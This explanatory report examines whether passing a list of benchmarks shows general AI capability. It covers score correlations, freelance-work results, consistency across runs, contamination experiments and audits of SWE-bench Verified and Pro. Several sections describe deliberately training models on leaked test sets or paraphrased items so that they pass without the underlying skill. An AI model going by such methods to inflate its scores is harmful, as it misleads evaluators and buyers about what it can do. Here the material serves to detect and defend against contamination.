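If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's comparison, models' average scores on five benchmarks would predict 68 percent of the variance in their scores on a sixth. Averaging ten benchmarks would raise this to only 70 percent, and no number of benchmarks could raise it above 73 percent. The best argument for a short list is therefore that a few good, varied tests predict performance on the next test nearly as well as a very long battery would.

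However, correlations show how similarly benchmarks rank models, not whether a model reaches the score a pass rule requires. Two benchmarks can rank all models in the same order even though the best model scores 95 percent on one and 3 percent on the other. To infer that a system will succeed at a new task, the committee also has to know how hard the task is for systems of this kind.

The prediction also assumes that the candidate resembles the models in the table, nearly all of which are general-purpose. A system built for the listed tasks would not fit the pattern, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain. A committee could use this as a check. If a system does far better on the named tasks than its results on 40 other benchmarks would suggest, somebody may have prepared it for the list.

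### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's analysis describes two worlds that would produce much the same table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. A pass on five tasks would be good evidence about a sixth in the deep world, but in the contingent world only if developers had worked on the sixth task too.

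Epoch AI's second component gives slight support to the contingent view. It separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the agent end are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and Epoch AI takes the pattern as a sign that the benefits didn't fully carry over to mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant, and the Claude models could be weaker at mathematics than other models even if much of the benefit carried over.

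Epoch AI warns that benchmarks also correlate more strongly when their results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer therefore analyzed four benchmarks period by period. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent for the next six months, and 64 percent after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The decline might mean that models are becoming more specialized, but Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few data to tell. The last period contains only four models, whose scores can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random numbers would give a large first component.

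Model size is a possible common cause that researchers can measure directly when developers publish it. In the data that Kearns analyzed, the dominant factor rose with the number of parameters, which accounted for 47 percent of its variance. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but this goes further than the results, because a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. The dominant factor also split into three when Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale without including size.

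If scores rise together because larger models are better at nearly everything, a large model's success on the list is still evidence about other work. Shared training data, which Krakauer also lists as a possible cause, would likewise help with any task that the internet covers well. The worst case for a pass rule is that scores rise together because every developer targets the same benchmarks. Success on the list would then be no evidence about tasks that nobody has targeted. Only experiments with targeted training, not a table of scores, can separate this cause from the others.

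### Predicting results on tasks left out

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores on one set of tasks predict scores on another. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, fitted a statistical model to the results of 55 models, and tried it on the other ten. For each of the ten, the method chose one question at a time, picking the one that would most reduce its uncertainty. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's accuracy on 112 tasks excluded from the question pool with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error fell below 6 points.

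The method needed little testing of each new model, but it relied on the results of 55 other models on the 112 tasks, which showed how hard each question was. A committee may not have such data. Krumdick and colleagues also predicted the results of new models only on familiar tasks, whereas a claim of general capability covers tasks that no model has tried. Their main analysis excluded models trained to reason at length, though a preliminary check suggested that the approach works for them too. And because the average error was 6 or 7 points, a system predicted to score 75 on a task may well fail a criterion of 70.

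Kearns came closer to the committee's problem by using weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to the missing subtask, and then predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16, against 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone, so scores on some subtasks helped predict scores on others beyond what size could explain. But the error ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.9 for questions about the order of events, and the committee would not know beforehand whether scores on a given task would be easy or hard to predict.

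A new type of model can also break a pattern that held for earlier ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how capable models are at harder work, in which AI judges compare transcripts from tests that nearly every model now passes. In a trial on past data, the method failed in early 2025, as reasoning models arrived, because judges from before that time underestimated them. The error was in the cautious direction, but it matters here because the first system with a serious claim to general capability may well be of a new type.

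### From benchmarks to paid work

Most benchmarks have short questions and answers that a computer can check, so models might do well on all of them and still be of little use at work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to measure performance on real freelance projects. Each of its 240 projects consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The projects include architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The organizers keep 230 of the projects private to keep them out of training data.

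In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 freelance projects, or 2.5 percent. GPT-5 succeeded on four, though it would have passed an 8-of-10 rule on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities with a criterion of 40. The evaluators rated 46 percent of the AI deliverables as poor in quality and 36 percent as incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. A freelance project works like a conjunctive rule, because the client wants every part of the brief done.

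Scores then rose quickly.

| When | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports a stronger harness, so the rise is not due to the model alone. The November figure, which is 99 projects, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

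Newer models generally do better on the index, as they do on benchmarks, so the common factor seems to extend to paid work. But the benchmark scores of 2025 were a poor guide to how well models would do on the index, and a committee that had passed GPT-5 on its abilities would have badly overestimated how well it could do freelance work. Better general ability would produce the later rise in index scores, but so would developers training models for this kind of work, so the rise doesn't show which of Epoch AI's two worlds we live in.

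A pass rule becomes demanding when the tasks are a random sample of real jobs. If a committee drew ten of the index's 240 projects at random and required eight successes, a system with Fable 5.2's success rate would pass about 1.5 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would leave some work untested, because the index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and it covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the platform that supplied most of the projects.

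### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Strong models can also fail at things that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions for which a person needs only common sense or good eyesight. For one of them, a model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers at Google wrote the questions in families of four close variants to check whether a model that solved one version also solved the others.

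One study tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The weakest model scored 19 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

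These rates do not apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers deliberately built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. But the gap between 97 and 86 percent shows how much a system's score depends on the definition of success. Suppose a committee draws ten families at random and asks one question from each. A system that is right 97 percent of the time passes an 8-of-10 rule almost always, and a 10-of-10 rule 74 percent of the time. If success instead means answering consistently across a family, which the system does for 86 percent of families, the chances fall to 84 and 22 percent.

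*EarthRecord*, a test about land-use changes visible in satellite images, shows the same effect on professional material. It tested 12 models three times each on 226 questions. The table gives the results for four of them, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right at least once in three runs | Right in a single run, on average | Right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
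| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 62% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 40% | 19% |

If Luna's runs were independent and all questions equally hard for it, it would get about 7 percent of them right three times in a row. It does so for 19 percent, which means it answers some questions reliably and its failures cluster on others. Still, its results were mixed on 100 of the 226 questions, where one run can succeed and the next fail.

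A rule that counts one success per task does not distinguish between a model that succeeds every time and one that succeeds only sometimes. This makes little difference for Opus 5.5, which succeeds every time on nearly everything it can do at all, but it can decide whether Haiku 5.5 passes. Haiku answers 78 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of three runs, close to the 80 percent that an 8-of-10 rule requires, but it answers only about half as many correctly in all three. The Marcus–Brundage terms leave open whether a model must succeed every time at writing legal briefs, but a law firm that files one every week would need to know the figure in the last column.

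## Experiments that train models on the test

Scores alone don't show why models do well on many benchmarks at once. Researchers can test the effect of targeted training directly by training a model on a benchmark and measuring what else improves.

### Nine test sets learned by heart

HELM-lite is a short version of HELM, Stanford University's public collection of tests for language models. It has ten scenarios, or kinds of task, and anyone can download the questions and answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on these test sets, answers included, to create models that cheat. They went through the material up to 100 times. The models were of three older types, BART, T5 and GPT-2, and had between 23 million and 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

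In the first condition, each model trained on one scenario and was then tested on all ten. After training on the test set of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, a BART model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7 percent on it, higher than any model on the public leaderboard as of 1 May 2025. The same model scored below 3 percent on each of the other nine scenarios. The smallest BART, with 23 million parameters, scored 87.2 percent on the scenario it trained on and at most 2.3 percent on any other.

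In the second condition, the researchers trained the models on nine scenarios and left out the tenth, repeating this until they had left out each scenario once. The table shows the 69-million-parameter BART in the run that left out OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

| Scenario | Best score on the leaderboard | BART |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 86.3 | 86.5 |
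| Legal questions (LegalBench) | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Translation (WMT-2014) | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | 82.9 | 99.4 |
| Factual questions (NQ-Closed) | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA), not in training | 97.2 | 0.0 |

If a task counts as a success when the system beats the best score on the leaderboard, BART has nine successes and passes a 9-of-10 rule, although it got no science question right. If success instead requires a score of 70 on each scenario, BART passes in all ten runs, whichever scenario the researchers left out. Hasan and colleagues report a score of 6.8 percent on the unseen scenario, but the ten results in their appendix average 3.7 percent and range from 0 to 15 percent.

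A conjunctive rule would stop most, but not all, of these models. NQ-Open and NQ-Closed both come from the Natural Questions dataset, and a model trained on one seems to have learned many of the answers to the other. When the researchers left NQ-Closed out of training, the 23-million-parameter BART still scored 73.5 percent on it and at least 82.8 percent on every other task, so it would pass all ten tasks at a criterion of 70 percent. A committee that holds back a task therefore has to check that models can't learn its answers from the other tasks on the list.

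The experiment proves that a system can pass without general capability, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. The researchers deliberately built a worst case, and models this small probably had little ability at the tasks to begin with. The models' zeros partly reflect a failure to answer in the required form, since guessing would earn about 25 percent on a four-option test. GPT-2, which did guess, scored 27 percent on MMLU when that was the scenario left out.

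Larger models can fare better after such training. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, describes mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then testing it on four benchmarks left out of the mix. When test material made up 16 percent of the mix, the model's score on CareQA, a set of health-care questions, rose from 39 to 56 percent. Its scores on the other three changed by less than two points. The test sets used in training included medical questions and many multiple-choice questions, and either could explain the gain on CareQA. The model's stories became somewhat less coherent and original.

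### How many copies it takes

Real leaks are usually accidental and much smaller, with a test question turning up a few times in web text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) imitated such leaks by training models from scratch and inserting questions from seven benchmarks into the training data a known number of times. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

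| Parameters | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Training on four copies of the test questions added 6 points to the smallest model's score and about 16 to the scores of the two largest. With a pass mark of 70, the model with 774 million parameters fails after training on four copies and passes after training on 12. A single copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003 percent of that model's training data.

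These models had read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which researchers once considered the most efficient amount. Developers now usually train for much longer, and training on other text gradually reduces the gain from seeing the test. For the smallest model, 12 copies of the test raised accuracy by 18 points after twice that amount of training, but had no detectable effect after 15 times that amount. Bordt and colleagues also gave four copies to a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose by 17 points, and further ordinary training removed 87 percent of the gain.

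How completely a model forgets is less certain. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of even 144 copies of a question could disappear after training on enough clean text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same questions, in which the effect was still statistically significant after a similar amount of further training.

The effect of a leak also depends on when it occurs in training. *Hubble* (2025) inserted test questions and other texts at different stages. A model with 1 billion parameters did not retain material that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained material from the last quarter better than material spread over the whole run. A developer who adds test questions at the end, when training data is usually chosen most selectively, therefore distorts the score most.

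A model can also appear to have forgotten test material when it has not. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models on five copies of two benchmarks, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP, and then on more than 23 billion tokens of clean text. Afterward, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then gave both groups identical further training on ordinary practice problems, and in nearly every comparison the contaminated models pulled ahead by 2 to 4 points. Even that small gain can turn a score of 67 into a pass when the threshold is 70. A developer who checks for contamination only before this last stage may miss it.

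### Memorized answers and rewritten questions

If a model has only memorized an answer, changing the question should remove its advantage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested this with MATH, whose problems require a written solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on as many as 3,162 copies of the test set. Up to ten copies made almost no difference, but at around 100 copies, scores became nearly perfect. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to about zero at every level of contamination they checked.

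A long memorized solution is also fragile, because one wrong word can make the rest wrong. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness. Raising that randomness from none to a common setting roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Testers can therefore detect crude memorization fairly easily, by changing the numbers in the problems or running the model with more randomness.

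These checks work less well if the training data contained rewritten versions of the test items. Suppose Tern trained on a version of the Portuguese contract with different parties, goods and dates, but not on the contract itself. A search for matching text would find nothing, yet the same solution would work. Kocyigit and Yildirim cite a 2023 experiment in which training on paraphrased and translated test items also raised scores.

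Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how far such gains spread. They split a benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, either on exact copies of the first half or on rewritten items with the same underlying logic. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a different but similar benchmark. For MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the control was a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, it was HumanEval, another programming test. The table gives the change in percentage points.

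| Training material | First half | Second half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies from MuSR | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| Rewritten items from MuSR | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| Exact copies from MBPP | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Rewritten items from MBPP | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on those it had trained on, but it did not improve on the detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The model had learned something that works throughout MuSR but perhaps nowhere else. A committee that holds back half of a benchmark would therefore see an excellent score on that half and could easily mistake it for evidence of general reasoning.

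The evidence that the gain does not extend to MuSR is weaker than the table suggests, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, and a test that hard may not show real improvement. The programming results also suggest that the gain can spread. Training on exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, but training on rewritten ones also improved scores on the second half and the control, which looks more like learning to program. On a third benchmark, which uses logic puzzles, rewritten items barely helped, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse.

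The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of test data, with four rewritten versions of each chosen item among 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen half of MuSR than matching models trained on clean data.

### Practice without any test items

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of training models for a test without using the test's own items, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Around that time, developers began adding practice questions and answers to their training data, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

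The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. This erased the newer models' advantage. Older models improved a great deal, while newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already trained on plenty of similar material.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that newer models scored higher because they had memorized the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant advantage when the researchers counted the answer each model gave the highest probability as its choice. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models were well ahead. The questions hadn't changed, so the newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions. Their lead on MMLU also vanished when the researchers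 removed the lettered options.

Developers can also aim training at a benchmark through their choice of ordinary text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmarks' practice questions and trained on the closest matches. This improved performance on nine of ten tasks and roughly matched the results of a strong existing method of choosing text that used twice as much computing. A developer who trained a model this way could truthfully say that the training set contained no test items.

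### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same ample practice before comparing scores, because they think nobody can police a ban on practice. On GSM8K, this moved models by an average of 7.7 places in a ranking of 56, and one model moved 21 places. The main drawbacks are the cost of training every model and the shortage of good practice material for many tasks.

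The result can also depend on the choice of practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one model with 1,000 problems from each of several collections, and its score on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. The model first practices on that example until it has learned the form of the task. It then attempts each test question many times without seeing the answer, and training rewards attempts that match its most frequent answer. When they trained the model on only half of the test questions, it scored almost the same on both halves.

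This preparation nearly eliminated a 27-point gap between a mathematics model and versions of it that developers had trained further. Only the models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. This suggests that the preparation can distinguish familiarity with a test from a more lasting improvement.

But equal preparation can hide a difference between models. If one bookkeeper already knows the tax rules and another learns them in a week of practice, they will score the same afterward, although only the first could have done the work without that week. The remedy has the same limitation for a buyer who may care about what models can do before any extra preparation.

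A pass rule doesn't rank models, so a committee would have to use the idea differently. It could give an older system that nobody considers general the same training as the candidate, then run it through the battery. If the older system also passes, the candidate's pass is weak evidence of general capability. This test would estimate how often trained narrow systems pass, the rate that accounted for the drop in the odds multiplier from 19 to 1.06 in the earlier calculation. For HELM-lite with access to the answers, that estimate already exists from a test of a model with 69 million parameters.

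### Whether reinforcement learning carries over

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked answers, while reinforcement learning has the model try problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, and several experiments suggest that its benefits extend beyond those subjects.

Kocyigit and Yildirim compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they were also ahead on related benchmarks, though by less, and in mathematics larger models carried over more of the gain. However, the related mathematics test consists of altered GSM8K problems, so some of what they count as transfer may be closer to success on rewritten items like those of Spiesberger and colleagues.

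*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one family of computer-generated puzzles and tested them on families left out of training. Training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29 percent and geometry by 22 percent. Training on games improved algebra by 22 percent, even though the models remained poor at the games. If this is typical, a developer who trains a system for a few demanding tasks may also improve it at others without trying to.

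Some reported transfer is smaller than it first appears. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports that practice with questions about charts raised performance on a visual mathematics benchmark by 55.6 percent, but this was a gain of about one point, to a score of 2.8. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements went from 13 to 65 percent on problems from MATH, which it had not practiced. But 42 of those 52 points came during the first stage of training, which used imitation. The original model had scored so low largely because it didn't write its answers in the form that the checking program required. The researchers credit reinforcement learning with the real transfer, which on this benchmark would be the last 10 points.

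All these experiments measure transfer between problems whose answers a computer can check. They give some reason to expect that a system trained on mathematics will do better at programming, but almost no reason to expect that it can plan a hospital's shifts.

### Learning a skill or fitting a test

Defenders of targeted training can fairly reply that people acquire skills by preparing. Nobody thinks a surgeon less competent for having practiced the operation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,000 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organizers let everyone train at altitude.

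The reply works for a claim about the listed tasks. Altitude training made athletes better at running in Mexico City, which was what the Games measured. But the reply doesn't defend a claim of general capability against Chollet's objection that developers can produce skill through training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a bolder version of the reply, in which developers may train for every common task, so that it would hardly matter in practice whether a model could cope with unfamiliar ones. They accept this as a legitimate aim but want developers to state it openly, and they doubt that filling in between familiar examples is always as good as handling something new. If developers take this route, a committee should treat a pass as a list of services the system offers and give no credit for untested ones.

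Experiments can distinguish learning a skill from fitting a test. Suppose Tern's developers keep a copy of the system from before they trained it on bakery tax returns, and give the copy the same amount of other training, including practice with the required forms. The copy scores 44 on bakeries and Tern scores 74. Both then do a restaurant's accounts, which neither was trained on. If Tern beats the copy by 24 points there, four fifths of its 30-point lead has carried over, and it has learned something about small-business accounts. If it leads by only 2 points, it has mostly learned the bakery test.

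The copy has to score well above chance and well below full marks on the comparison task, or a real difference may not show. The task also has to differ from the test in more than wording, since a model can improve on unseen questions from the same benchmark without improving on anything else. Even if the improvement carried over completely to restaurants, it would establish only a skill in accounting. To show general capability, Tern would also have to succeed at kinds of work very different from anything in its targeted training.

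A developer could run this comparison before announcing a pass, though it would require a second training run. Outsiders usually can't, because they have neither the earlier copy nor the training data.

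## Audits of public benchmarks: how leaked tasks distort a threshold

Without the training data or an earlier copy of a model, outsiders can still look for signs that the finished model was trained on a test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) covers more than 50 techniques and divides them by whether the training data is open. Auditors can search open data for the test questions, but when the data is closed they have to infer exposure from the model's behavior. Some techniques require gray-box access, which means access to the probability the model gives each token. Others require only black-box access to the model's answers, which any user has.

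| Check | What auditors need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test's wording | The training data | Paraphrases and translations escape the search |
| See whether the model finds the test's text unusually predictable | Token probabilities | Text can be predictable for other reasons |
| Ask for details that the question doesn't reveal, such as the official solution | Answers | Exposure can help a model that can't quote what it saw |
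| Hide a wrong answer option and ask the model to supply it | Answers | Some options are easy to guess |
| Reword known questions or change their numbers | Answers and altered questions | The altered questions may be harder |
| Write a new twin of an old test | Answers and people to write the twin | The twin may differ in difficulty |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists a tool that uses a strong language model to find rephrased copies of benchmark tasks, which a text search misses. The tool is expensive, and its results depend on the model's judgment.

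*ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as a score that doesn't carry over to reworded questions, to synthetic questions of the same kind or to another benchmark for the same task, so it doesn't require a search for leaked tasks. It measures how much a model's score changes between the original test and the second one, then compares that change with those of other models. If every model drops by 5 points, the second test is probably harder, but if one drops by 20, its first score was probably inflated. This suits a committee, which cares more about inflated scores than about exposure itself. But the comparison can miss inflation that all the models share and, if the second test is too similar to the first, the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

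GSM1k is a well-known twin of GSM8K, made up of new school mathematics problems in the same style. According to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, models including Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 8B scored as much as 10 percent higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The models may have seen the GSM8K questions themselves or only similar problems.

### How much a clean result is worth

Tests that use token probabilities to detect contamination have a poor record. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers, identified eight kinds of assumption behind the detection methods and tested three of them. Methods that relied on those three could do about as well as random guessing on text from models' main training data. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that no technique tested could reliably identify contaminated mathematics problems, and that combining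 techniques didn't help much. Mathis suspects that incidental exposure during early training leaves fainter traces than deliberate fine-tuning does.

*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reports a new black-box method that, across 11 models, detected 116 of 129 cases in which a model had trained on a dataset, with 9 false alarms in 179 cases in which it hadn't. The researchers set the threshold for each model using only the other models, so the result gives some idea of how the method would do on a new model. Older black-box methods detected at most 51 of the 129 cases, with about as many false alarms. Min-K%, a gray-box method based on the least predictable words in a text, detected 16.

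These rates determine what a committee can conclude when a check finds nothing. A clean result from the new method divides the odds that the model trained on the dataset by about 9. A clean result from Min-K% lowers those odds by only 7 percent, so it offers almost no reassurance. Auditors who find nothing should therefore report their test's power, the chance that it would have detected contamination if it were present. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) calculates power only after choosing its best measure on separate data, so that the choice doesn't inflate the estimate.

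Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of contamination and, according to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no existing detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. The success of *Uncovering the Tells* is an exception only for whole datasets. A committee with ten named tasks needs to know about each one, and a single task offers far less text to examine. A clean result can also go out of date, because the next web crawl may pick up the test, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out.

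### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a public benchmark going wrong. Its problems are resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To succeed, its code must pass tests that fail until the issue is fixed and tests that check that everything else still works. The model never sees either set of tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

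OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of those problems.

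| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the code | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the solver must make a program that draws diagrams of code take account of Python's type hints. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another problem, the tests check for three fixes that the original developers made at once to a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of the faults.

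OpenAI audited problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the 500. If those problems could be solved only with inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6 percent. Once scores reached 80.9 percent, better models would have had almost no room to score higher.

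Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, a Django problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. The 31 successes are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the top score rose in six months. OpenAI doesn't show, however, that all of them came from leaked knowledge.

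OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for recall. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and official fix for each problem, and 15 turns to get the same details out of each model. One judge model rated how much new detail the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems.

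Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of leakage than others. Gemini received only a problem's identifier, yet it produced details of the description and the changed line of code, with the correct line numbers. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code from the Astropy project word for word, but the official fix deletes those lines, so they were already in the public code and a model taking the test would see them anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The audit gives good evidence of leakage but doesn't estimate how many points the leakage added.

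Strict tests lower a count of successes, and leaked solutions raise it. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions rejects correct work, while a leaked fix can let a system pass a task it couldn't otherwise do. A committee can't rely on the two errors to cancel, because they tend to affect different systems. A capable system that has never seen the fix chooses its own function name and fails, while one that has memorized the fix supplies the expected name and passes. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage, and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), which checks models in isolated sessions, also identifies problems that are both contaminated and flawed.

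### The recommended successor

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's recall test had found less leakage on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, less than five months later.

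OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined those tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27 percent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken, which excludes any faults in the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

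Some tests were too strict, but others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. These faults could therefore also help a weak system, unlike those OpenAI had emphasized in SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests were the fault chosen most often by the engineers for 9.4 percent of the tasks and by the agents for 4.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found weak tests more often than any other fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an address. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports another audit, by Datacurve, which found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was promoting a rival benchmark.

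The top score also shows that models often succeed on broken tasks. It rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent (about 587 tasks) in eight months. A model with that score must have succeeded on at least 56 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or at least 105 if 249 are. On those tasks, the test may have been weak, or the model may have guessed what a strict test required or known the answer.

Even sound tests leave out much of what developers want from a fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers decided whether they would accept models' solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes, so METR scaled the results so that those fixes count as 100 percent. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' solutions was about 24 percentage points below the automatic tests' pass rate.

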